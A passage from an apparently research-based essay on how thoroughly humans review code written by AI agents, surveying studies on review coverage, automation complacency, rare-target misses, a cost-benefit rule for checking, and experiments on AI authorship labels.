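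These figures don't show how many defects the reviewers missed. Reviewers of sound code would find no defects to comment on, but could usually still suggest ways to make it clearer. But several interviewees complained that reviewers looked for easy problems. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing faults in security or in how the program organised its data. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, which left out the briefest reviews.

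Beller and colleagues looked at what programmers changed in their code during review, since programmers can ignore comments or make improvements that nobody requested. They classified more than 1,400 changes in two projects that reviewed everything, ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. About 75% of the changes made the code easier to maintain, for example by correcting a comment or renaming something, and about 25% altered what the program did. These percentages are shares of the changes made during review, so they don't show what fraction of functional defects reviewers catch.

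Beller and colleagues took two samples of tasks from ConQAT and one from GROMACS, projects they had chosen for their strict policies. In two of the three samples, more than half of the tasks passed review with no change to the code. Some of this code was probably good enough already, and the ConQAT developers explained that many tasks in one sample came from two people who were used to working together. But reviews that led to no changes were clearly normal before coding agents existed.

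### Whether thinner review led to more defects

McIntosh and colleagues tested whether poorly reviewed code had more defects after release. They studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, used to build applications, and VTK and ITK, used for graphics and image analysis. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects developers fixed in the six months after release. They used a statistical model to account for the component's size, its earlier defects and other known risk factors.

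Components with lower review coverage tended to have more defects, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Components with full coverage also had defects. In Qt 5.0.0, developers had reviewed every change in 87% of the components that later proved defective, compared with 90% of all components.

The researchers then looked only at fully reviewed components, leaving out VTK because it had too few. In all three remaining releases, components with a larger share of silent approvals had more defects. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted up to five extra defects in a component if the people who wrote the changes were the only ones to approve at least 84% of them. This is a worst-case estimate because the researchers rounded every fraction of a defect up to a whole one. Hasty review, meaning approval at more than 200 lines an hour, mattered in only one release.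 The researchers had to estimate speed from the time between submission and approval, so they would miss a reviewer who waited two days and then skimmed the change in a minute.

A longer version of the work, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2016), also linked defects to reviewers' lack of expertise. However, the findings did not hold up well in a later replication. *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data and added six releases of Google's Chrome browser. The importance of each review measure varied from release to release and depended on which other measures were in the model. Removing all the review measures barely reduced the share of the variation in defects that the model explained. For Qt 5.0, it fell from 62% to 61%.

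Krutauz and colleagues found no direct link between the review measures and later defects. Silent approvals were more common in code with many past defects, and such code tends to have more defects later whether or not anyone comments on it. This weakens the case that thin review caused the defects, but it doesn't show that review is useless. Chrome requires a review of every change, so its records can't show what would have happened without one.

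### Missing context, large changes and file order

Reviewers at Microsoft said their main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Reviewers often tried to understand a change better by running the code or talking to the author in person. Such conversations may have made a review more thorough without appearing in its record.

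Records from other projects also suggest that familiarity matters. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues studied six releases of Qt and the cloud-computing platform OpenStack in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*. Even fully reviewed modules were more likely to have defects when more of the people involved had seldom written or reviewed code in them before. Krutauz and colleagues found a less consistent effect of expertise, so the survey is probably better evidence here than the defect counts.

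Large changes are harder to review because the reviewer has more to understand at once. Developers in the ConQAT project made more alterations during review when a change was larger, but a large change also contains more to correct, so this doesn't mean that reviewers read large changes as carefully as smaller ones. Mixing unrelated work also makes a change harder to review. If a developer fixes payment timeouts and reorganises the checkout page in the same pull request, the reviewer has to work out which lines belong to which task.

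The usual advice is to split such a change. Di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The participants first added three features to a small computer game to learn how it worked. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files, which contained three planted defects. Half received the changes as one pull request, and the other half received them as two, one for a new feature and one for reorganising existing code.

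| Result for each group of 14 reviewers | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Splitting the change reduced false alarms, but it did not help reviewers find more defects, finish sooner or understand the purpose of the change better. The difference in suggested improvements could easily be due to chance. Even the result for false alarms is uncertain, because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Di Biase and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, in which participants did better on review tasks when the changes were separate and took about as long.

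The size of a change may still matter despite these two results. Both of di Biase's groups read the same amount of code, and 100 lines is not much. Di Biase and colleagues cite other research in which reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones.

The experiment is also a better baseline for missed defects than the project records, because the researchers knew how many defects there were. The two groups together found 37 out of a possible 84, or 44%, and only one person found the third defect. These reviewers had just worked on the program, knew to look for functional errors, and had no time limit. The figure would be different for other defects, but it shows that people can miss more than half of the defects in a short change that other people wrote.

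The order of the files may matter too. Review tools list the changed files in a default order, which may not put the riskiest first, and a reviewer working down a long list may read the last files less carefully. If the payment fix changed a dozen files and the retry code came last, the reviewer might reach it after spending most of their effort on formatting and names.

### The baseline for AI-written code

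Project records show that, before coding agents, many projects merged human-written code with no recorded review, no comments or no requested changes, though the records seldom show how long anyone spent reading. So if AI-written code often goes unreviewed or is approved without comment, that alone is not evidence of a new problem. To show that reviewers have become less thorough, researchers would need to compare reviews of AI-written changes with reviews of human-written changes of similar size and difficulty, preferably in the same projects.

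Even if reviewers are as thorough as before, approving a change without comment is riskier when the developer who requested it has not read the agent's code either.

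## Why reviewers check less as volume rises and errors become rarer

Coding agents can submit changes faster than people can read them, and as agents improve, fewer of those changes contain a defect. Both trends can lead reviewers to check each change less, either because their attention drifts without their noticing or because they decide, rightly or wrongly, that checking isn't worth the time.

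### Complacency

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely when it has usually worked. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine's reliability kept changing.

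When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, however reliable the automation was. They became complacent only when they also had other work to do. Code reviewers nearly always have other work, because they have their own code to write.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also discussed automation bias, in which people follow an automated system's advice instead of checking for themselves. It can lead people to accept wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a reviewer approves the payment fix because the automated checks found no problem.

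Much of this research concerns people watching instruments, where a failure is visible to anyone who looks. The closest evidence from code review is *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about all code. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, though size is only a rough guide to difficulty. These figures are consistent with complacency, but reviewers may also have learned, correctly, that most of the agents' work was acceptable. Distinguishing these explanations would require a count of the defects that reviewers missed.

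### Rare targets

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts doing their normal work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, into the workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the X-rays showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 X-rays in a laboratory, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers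 found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible. The two settings differed in other ways, but the researchers point out that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change consistently. The shift in willingness was larger when people were told after each picture whether they were right, perhaps because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

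Mind wandering may explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and occasionally asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between rare and common targets.

How often each kind of target appears also affects how likely people are to spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes research by Mitroff and Biggs on players of an airport-screening game, who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer may often encounter unclear names in an agent's work but very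 rarely encounter a retry that charges a customer twice. A reviewer checking for that bug is looking for a rare target, even if the agent's code often has something wrong with it.

### How far visual search resembles reading code

Some causes of missed targets in these experiments should matter less in code review. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), 20 young adults looked for tools in 1,400 pictures, spending less than three seconds on average on each picture. When only 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 31% of the tools, but those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed only 10%. Evidently they had often seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. A code reviewer usually takes longer than three seconds and can reconsider before the change is merged. Reviewers also seldom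 learn straight away whether an approval was right, and immediate feedback made the shift larger in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined.

However, slower work doesn't eliminate the problem. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, according to Fleck and Mitroff, but those in the hospital experiment still missed more cancers when cancer was rare.

A larger difference is that a searcher already knows what a hammer looks like, while a reviewer has to work out what the code should do before they can recognize an omission such as the missing idempotency key. Visual search experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a reviewer will think of the lost reply at all.

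It may better explain what happens after a reviewer notices a possible fault. Suppose she sees that the retry sends no key. She will probably ask about it if the agent's last few changes had faults, but if the last fifty were fine, she may assume that code elsewhere adds the key. That would be analogous to the reluctance to report a target that Caruso and colleagues found, though none of these experiments measured that reluctance in people reading code.

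### When checking pays

A reviewer can also check less as a deliberate decision. Checking is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the change has a defect, *d* is the chance that checking finds it, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a change costs $100 of the reviewer's time and finds 60% of defects, and that each defect found avoids a loss of $5,000. If 5% of changes are defective, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $150, which is more than it costs. But a reviewer who believes that only 1% are defective would value the same check at $30 and think it wasteful. Checking breaks even at a defect rate of $100 / (0.6 × $5,000), or about 3.3%. A reviewer who skips the check may therefore be reasoning correctly from a wrong estimate of the defect rate.

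Higher volume raises the cost of checking. When forty changes are waiting, half an hour spent on one is half an hour taken from the others, so a check costs more than the reviewer's wages. If that cost rises to $200, checking is no longer worthwhile even at a defect rate of 5%. Complexity makes checking slower and less likely to succeed, which fits with experiments in which it led to more wrong approvals.

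The rule also doesn't specify whose time and losses to count. The reviewer spends the time, while the company and its customers usually bear most of the loss. A reviewer who considers only her own time and losses will skip checks that the company would want her to make.

### How long to check

Real reviewers also decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding a defect within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Each further minute is less likely to find the defect than the one before. If a missed defect costs *L* minutes of later work and a defect found in time costs *R* minutes to repair, the reviewer should stop when one more minute of checking would save only one minute of expected loss:

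*p* × *e*^(−*V*/κ) × (*L* − *R*)/κ = 1

The part *p* × *e*^(−*V*/κ) is the chance that the change has a defect that the reviewer has not found. At the stopping point it equals κ/(*L* − *R*), which doesn't depend on *p*. So if reviewers know the true error rate and stop at the right time, the same share of changes gets through with a defect, however good the author is.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *L* is 600 minutes. A well-informed reviewer checks for about 12 minutes if 10% of changes are defective and about 9 minutes if 5% are, and in both cases lets a defect through in 0.85% of changes. That share falls only if the author's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer shouldn't check at all. Above that rate, better code saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the share of changes with a missed defect.

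If the true rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%, she checks for less than a minute and lets a defect through in 8.5% of changes, ten times as many as before. Per change, she spends about 12 fewer minutes checking, but the extra defects add about 46 minutes of later work, a net loss of about 34 minutes. The opposite mistake, believing that the error rate is ten times higher than it is, wastes only about 7 minutes. These figures depend on simplifying assumptions, such as at most one important defect per change. However quickly checking finds defects, though, a lower estimate of the error rate never gives a reviewer reason to check longer.

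Lijo tested this on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, not on people. The model reviewed short business briefs, each with nine figures from company accounts that it could look up. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained one. The model let no errors through when Lijo told it this rate. When Lijo instead told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

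The model was right not to check, given what it had been told. The misleading error rate caused the failures, and the model corrected an error every time it looked at a line that exposed it. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. The model also tended to check either every figure or none, while the theory predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate.

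A model's response to costs stated in its instructions is poor evidence about human reviewers, who are seldom told those costs or the error rate. Lijo also reanalyses an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Over-trust could explain these results, but so could the consultants having little to lose in an experiment.

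### How better code can let more defects through

The share of changes with an undetected defect can fall while the number of undetected defects rises. The following numbers are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 300 |
| Share that are defective | 10% | 5% |
| Defective changes | 10 | 15 |
| Share of defects caught in review | 60% | 40% |
| Defects caught | 6 | 6 |
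| Defects that escape | 4 | 9 |

Nine defects reach the program instead of four, even though each change is half as likely to contain a defect and the chance that a given change adds an undetected one falls from 4% to 3%. If reviewers had still caught 60% of defects, six would have escaped, so higher volume accounts for two of the five extra defects and weaker checking for the other three. To keep the number at four, reviewers would have had to catch 73% of defects while reading three times as many changes.

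The team might not notice, because reviewers catch six defects in both cases. A manager who counts only the defects found in review would see no difference until the missed ones caused trouble.

A fall from 60% to 40% is not extreme, either. With no more reviewer hours than before, each change would get a third of the time. If Lijo's formula for finding defects holds, reviewers would then catch only about 26% of them, and 11 would escape.

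### What makes AI-written code expensive to check

The effort of checking a change depends partly on how well the reviewer already understands it, and a developer reviewing an agent's change hasn't gained that understanding by writing it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that writing code forces programmers to understand it, because otherwise their changes usually fail. Reviewing code that already passes its tests doesn't require that understanding, so reviewers can believe they understand a change when they don't. Spinellis bases this last claim on psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices, not on measurements of code reviewers.

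Reviewers also lack the author's reasons. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' opinions, describes how a reviewer of AI-written code must work out what the code is meant to do before checking whether it does it. This takes longer and can be discouraging. One practitioner called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable". These are opinions, so they show what reviewers find hard but not how much longer the review takes.

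Reviewers may also lose the skill that checking requires, or never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that participants who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test skills close to those a reviewer needs. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

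Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. How they used it seemed to matter, but they chose this themselves, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

Other experiments have found mixed overall effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, a modest gain that mostly lasted at least a week. It also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. These results don't show how quickly an experienced programmer's skill fades without practice, but they suggest that someone who learns to build payment systems by having an agent write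 them may be less able to review one. In the checking rule, that reviewer has a higher *c* and a lower *d*, so checking is worthwhile less often even if she judges *p* correctly.

### When checking less is the right decision

If errors really are rare, checking less is sensible. Evans and colleagues say that reluctance to report rare events is usually adaptive. For example, a light in the sky is probably not a flying saucer. By the checking rule, a team that spends $100 on a check worth $30 wastes $70, and its reviewers could use the time on a riskier change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta built on this reasoning. RADAR picks out low-risk changes and replaces human review of them with automated checks, so that people can concentrate on riskier ones.

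Some of the checking in Lijo's experiment was wasted. A smaller model drafted 140 briefs and made no mistakes of its own. When the reviewing model had no information about the drafter, it checked every line of 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. Drafting and reviewing together took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model write the briefs alone.

It is hard for a team to know that errors are rare. If it carefully checks *n* changes and finds no defects, it can be 95% confident only that the defect rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is under the 3.3% break-even point in the earlier example, it would need about 90 changes in a row without a defect. Even that assumes the checks would catch every defect, which human review often fails to do. Because experience with one model or kind of task is a poor guide to another, the team would also need new evidence when it switched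 models or gave the agent different work, and it would have none if it had already stopped checking.

A low defect rate also doesn't justify skipping a check when a defect would be very expensive. If the payment fix could charge thousands of customers twice and cost the shop $50,000, the break-even defect rate falls from 3.3% to 0.33%. The reviewer who believes that only 1% of changes are defective should still check it, because a $100 check would be worth $300.

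## Experiments on reviewing code that is AI-written or labelled so

The code itself and the knowledge that an AI wrote it could each change how carefully a reviewer reads an agent's pull request. Alarcon's comparison of GenProg's repairs with human ones mixed these two influences, but several later experiments separated them by putting different labels on identical code. Few of these experiments counted the faults that reviewers missed, so most of the evidence is about attention, opinions and decisions.

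### The first experiments

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and differences in code review using medical imaging and eye-tracking*, showed software engineers in a brain scanner patches labelled as written by a person or a machine. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) report in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* that the engineers rejected patches with the machine label more often and admitted to a bias against machines about three times as large as their gender bias. The engineers had some reason to be doubtful, because the supposed machine worked entirely alone and language models were not yet writing much code.

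In the same year, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (*Trustworthiness perceptions in code review*) recorded where reviewers looked. According to *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when a label presented a patch as automated. This is sensible if somebody other than the patch's author wrote the tests. But a reviewer who turned to the tests in the payment fix would find nothing wrong.

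*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) compared code from GitHub Copilot with human-written code. The two were about equally complex and readable, but the 21 programmers in the experiment looked less at Copilot's code, and Al Madi warned of complacency. Most later results conflict with this one. However, the programmers saw different code from each source rather than the same code under two labels, so a difference in the code could explain the result.

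In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues had 28 developers check and repair code that Copilot had generated, and told only half of them where it came from. The others often didn't realise that a model had written it, although there were some clues. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), another account of the experiment, describes Copilot's code as having more comments than human code, better syntax and weaker logic.

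The developers who knew that Copilot wrote the code searched it more and did better at the task, though their workload was also higher. This knowledge did not identify any particular mistake, so it probably helped by making them look harder. They also relied more on Copilot, so some of the improvement may have come from its help with the repairs. With only 14 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

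### Where reviewers look, and for how long

When people read code, their eyes rest on one spot and then jump to another. Researchers call the rests fixations and the jumps saccades. Khojah and colleagues counted rests of more than 200 milliseconds as fixations, and added up the fixations on each segment of code to measure how long a reviewer spent taking it in. They used the length of the saccades to measure how closely the reviewer scanned the code, because short jumps suggest reading line by line, while long ones suggest a broad scan that may skip things.

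The 32 participants worked for 20 organisations and had an average of seven years' experience in the industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each file. People had written all the code before October 2021, when AI coding tools were not yet in wide use. In two of the four files, the researchers highlighted one or two segments and added a header stating that "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool, had generated them. The header included the prompt, the instructions supposedly given to the tool. Other participants saw the same segments with no header.

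Participants looked at the segments for longer when they had the AI label. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line segment that otherwise took 15, and about 15 extra seconds on a more complex segment of 25 lines, an increase of 60%. The label made almost no difference to very short segments. It also made no detectable difference to how closely people scanned the code, since the average eye jump was between about 85 and 110 pixels either way.

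Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but were no more thorough. The claim about thoroughness depends on how well saccade length measures it. A reviewer who rereads a segment or stops at a difficult condition is being more thorough, but may not make shorter saccades. The paper cites an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers who looked at faulty code for longer found more faults, though people who have found a fault also have a reason to keep looking at it. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but chose not to score whether participants found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped reviewers find faults.

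Some of the extra time may also have come from other parts of the label. The highlighting drew attention to the segment, and the prompt gave reviewers something to compare it with. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement that the code had to meet, seven as documentation that explained the code, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. That is a good way to find code that departs from the prompt, but it can't reveal what the prompt left out. For example, if the prompt for the payment fix was "resend the charge after a timeout", the faulty code would match it.

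In interviews afterwards, many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same approach and criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound, so they concentrated on readability and on whether the code matched the rest of the project, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. The payment fix is tidy but logically wrong, so reviewers who trusted AI more would probably be less likely to catch the error, even if they spent as long on the review.

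One participant, a game developer, explained why complicated code might take longer to review under an AI label. If a person had written something strangely complex, the developer would assume there was a reason for it, because the person had gone to the trouble of writing it. The same code from an AI would look suspicious. This suspicion is reasonable, since complexity takes a model no effort to produce, and it led at least this reviewer to be more critical.

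### Whether a label changes the decision

GitHub and similar websites let people propose a revision to code in response to a reviewer's comment, and others can accept it with one click. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject one such revision. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Some revisions were correct and others were wrong.

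Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and it didn't detectably change the effect of complexity. This doesn't prove that labels make no difference, because each comparison involved far fewer than 385 people. Only participants who saw a wrong revision could accept one by mistake, and the researchers had divided them between simple and complex code and between the two labels.

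Singh and colleagues had predicted that complexity would increase over-compliance, because people under mental strain tend to rely on quick judgements and accept a ready-made suggestion. But a fault in complex code is also harder to find, even for somebody who reads every line. Either explanation could account for more people accepting wrong revisions. If people were accepting whatever they were shown, they should also have accepted more of the correct revisions.

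The problem isn't specific to AI. Agents' pull requests were hardly more complex than people's in the comparison of Python projects that also looked for redundant functions. If agents take on more complex work, reviewers will probably approve more of their mistakes, as they probably would if a person took on more complex work.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether people would change their minds after being told who wrote the code. They showed participants two patches for each of four real security faults in Java programs and asked which was better. After each choice, the researchers said that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let the participant choose again. They attributed the chosen patch to the person in half the rounds and to the AI in the other half. In fact, GPT-4o and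 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches. The analysis covers 93 people, 79 of them Master's students and 14 professionals.

Some participants switched to the patch that a person had supposedly written, and some of them said they did so because of its author. Most ignored the information about who wrote the patches. The researchers had checked that both patches in each pair worked, so a participant who thought them equally good lost nothing by choosing the "human" one. But participants had already explained their first choice in writing, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Reviewers who know the source from the start might react more strongly.

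Participants gave 372 explanations for their first choices, of which 45% mentioned security and 36% mentioned how easy the patch was to understand. Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, and students in 49%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took correctness for granted because they knew that every patch had passed its tests. Fourteen professionals are too few to establish this, but a reviewer who reasoned this way would approve the payment fix.

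The researchers also asked eight simple questions to check that people were paying attention, such as the name of a method that a patch had added. They discarded 26 of the 119 complete responses they had permission to use, because those participants got at least five questions wrong. More than a fifth of these volunteers had apparently not read the patches properly. All 26 were students, who earned bonus points for taking part, so they may have had little interest in the task itself.

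### What reviewers think of an author who used AI

Other experiments have tested whether people think less of an author who admits to using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing, and found that people trusted others less for disclosing that they had used AI. Gai, Hou and Tu (2025), in *Competence penalty is a barrier to the adoption of new technology*, found that code reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI 9% less competent. Almost all of the difference came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

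Butler and colleagues repeated the test with 447 Microsoft engineers, 98% of whom used AI to generate code at least occasionally. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers added a sentence to the commit message stating that the author had or hadn't used AI to help write the code. They also showed the author's rank on the page, as either Level 1, the most junior, or Principal. They assigned these labels at random, so each piece of code appeared under every combination.

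The AI label made almost no difference. It lowered ratings of the author's competence by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence interval, from a decrease of 0.13 to an increase of 0.06, excludes an effect as large as the one Gai and colleagues found. But engineers rated a Principal's competence 0.18 standard deviations higher than a junior author's, and the Principal's code 0.15 higher, though the code was identical. Yabesi and colleagues found no effect of seniority on students' ratings of code quality, perhaps because students have less experience working under senior engineers.

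Neither label changed how many comments engineers left, which was the study's closest, though rough, measure of scrutiny. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the researchers did not score whether the engineers found them. Some engineers left no comments on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers required at least one comment.

Some engineers may not have noticed the AI label. Among those who wrote optional feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the code was labelled as written with AI, compared with 7 of 236 when it was labelled as written without it. The label also described AI as an assistant to a human author who was still responsible for the code. Reviewers may react differently when an agent has done the work alone. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and would benefit if disclosing their use carried no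 penalty.

A better opinion of the author doesn't necessarily mean a less careful review, or the reverse. Participants in Khojah's experiment who trusted AI could still spend longer on the code with an AI label. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues call the evidence on labels mixed and say it depends on the task and the outcome measured. The results conflict less if one separates reviewers' opinion of the author from how carefully they review. Labels have lowered some reviewers' opinion of the author and made others look for longer, but an AI label didn't make people measurably less careful in any of the experiments that put different labels on identical code.

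### Finding a model's mistakes

Faults that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than the ones that models make. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested people on real mistakes by models, but in assertions rather than whole programs. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true and reports an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program, because assertions are much shorter.

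The researchers showed 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. Half were wrong. Each assertion came with a short function and a description of what the function should do. Participants assumed that the function was correct and judged whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly.

In one example, the function takes two lists and returns the items that appear in both, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion looks plausible, but it doesn't remove duplicates from the first list. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1], so it fails. A programmer can find the mistake by trying an input with a repeated number, but is less likely to notice it by checking that the assertion includes sorting and common items.

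Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it did not indicate which judgements were unreliable.

Their approval was still weak evidence that an assertion was right. Suppose that 80% of a model's assertions are correct, the same share as in the earlier example about documentation. If a programmer from this experiment approves one, the probability that it is correct is

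(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.51 × 0.2) = 0.592 / 0.694, or about 85%.

The review has raised the probability by only five percentage points, assuming that people would judge just as well when only a fifth of the assertions were wrong. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people might then accept an even larger share of the wrong ones.

Some assertions came with an explanation in ordinary language, but overall the explanations did not help. Programmers did worse when an explanation was inaccurate than when it was accurate. Inaccurate explanations also made them more confident. Their average confidence was 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 when there was no explanation. A reviewer who reads an agent's comments before its code may have the same problem.

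Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten developers to think aloud as they judged five of the functions. The developers often compared each part of the assertion with the matching part of the function's description. This may be a good way to notice a missing part. In the main experiment, programmers' ratings of how completely an assertion covered the function's behaviour did rise slightly with the number of bugs it could detect. But an assertion can have a part for every requirement even when one of those parts is wrong.

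The experiment didn't include assertions written by people, so it doesn't show that a model's mistakes are harder to find than a person's. In di Biase's experiment, people also missed many faults in human-written code, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. Newer models make different mistakes from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They may make fewer obvious ones, and the remaining mistakes would then be harder to find.

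Comments can also influence whether people adopt a model's code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), participants tried to solve a programming puzzle, received an AI-written solution with or without comments, and then revised their own. The comments affected how closely their final code resembled the AI's, regardless of expertise. This resemblance measures adoption, not whether people checked the code, and copying a correct solution is sensible.

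People can also be overconfident about code they write with an AI's help. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. This suggests that reviewers should not be reassured when someone submitting AI-assisted code is sure it is safe. The study doesn't show how thorough reviewers are, because the participants were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's.

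### How these tasks differ from ordinary review

Review at work usually involves more code, more distractions and fewer mistakes per change than these experiments did.

| Experiment | Participants | What each person judged | Did the researchers score wrong approvals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 | Four files of about 77 lines, with up to 10 minutes each | No |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 | One proposed revision in a set of changes | Yes |
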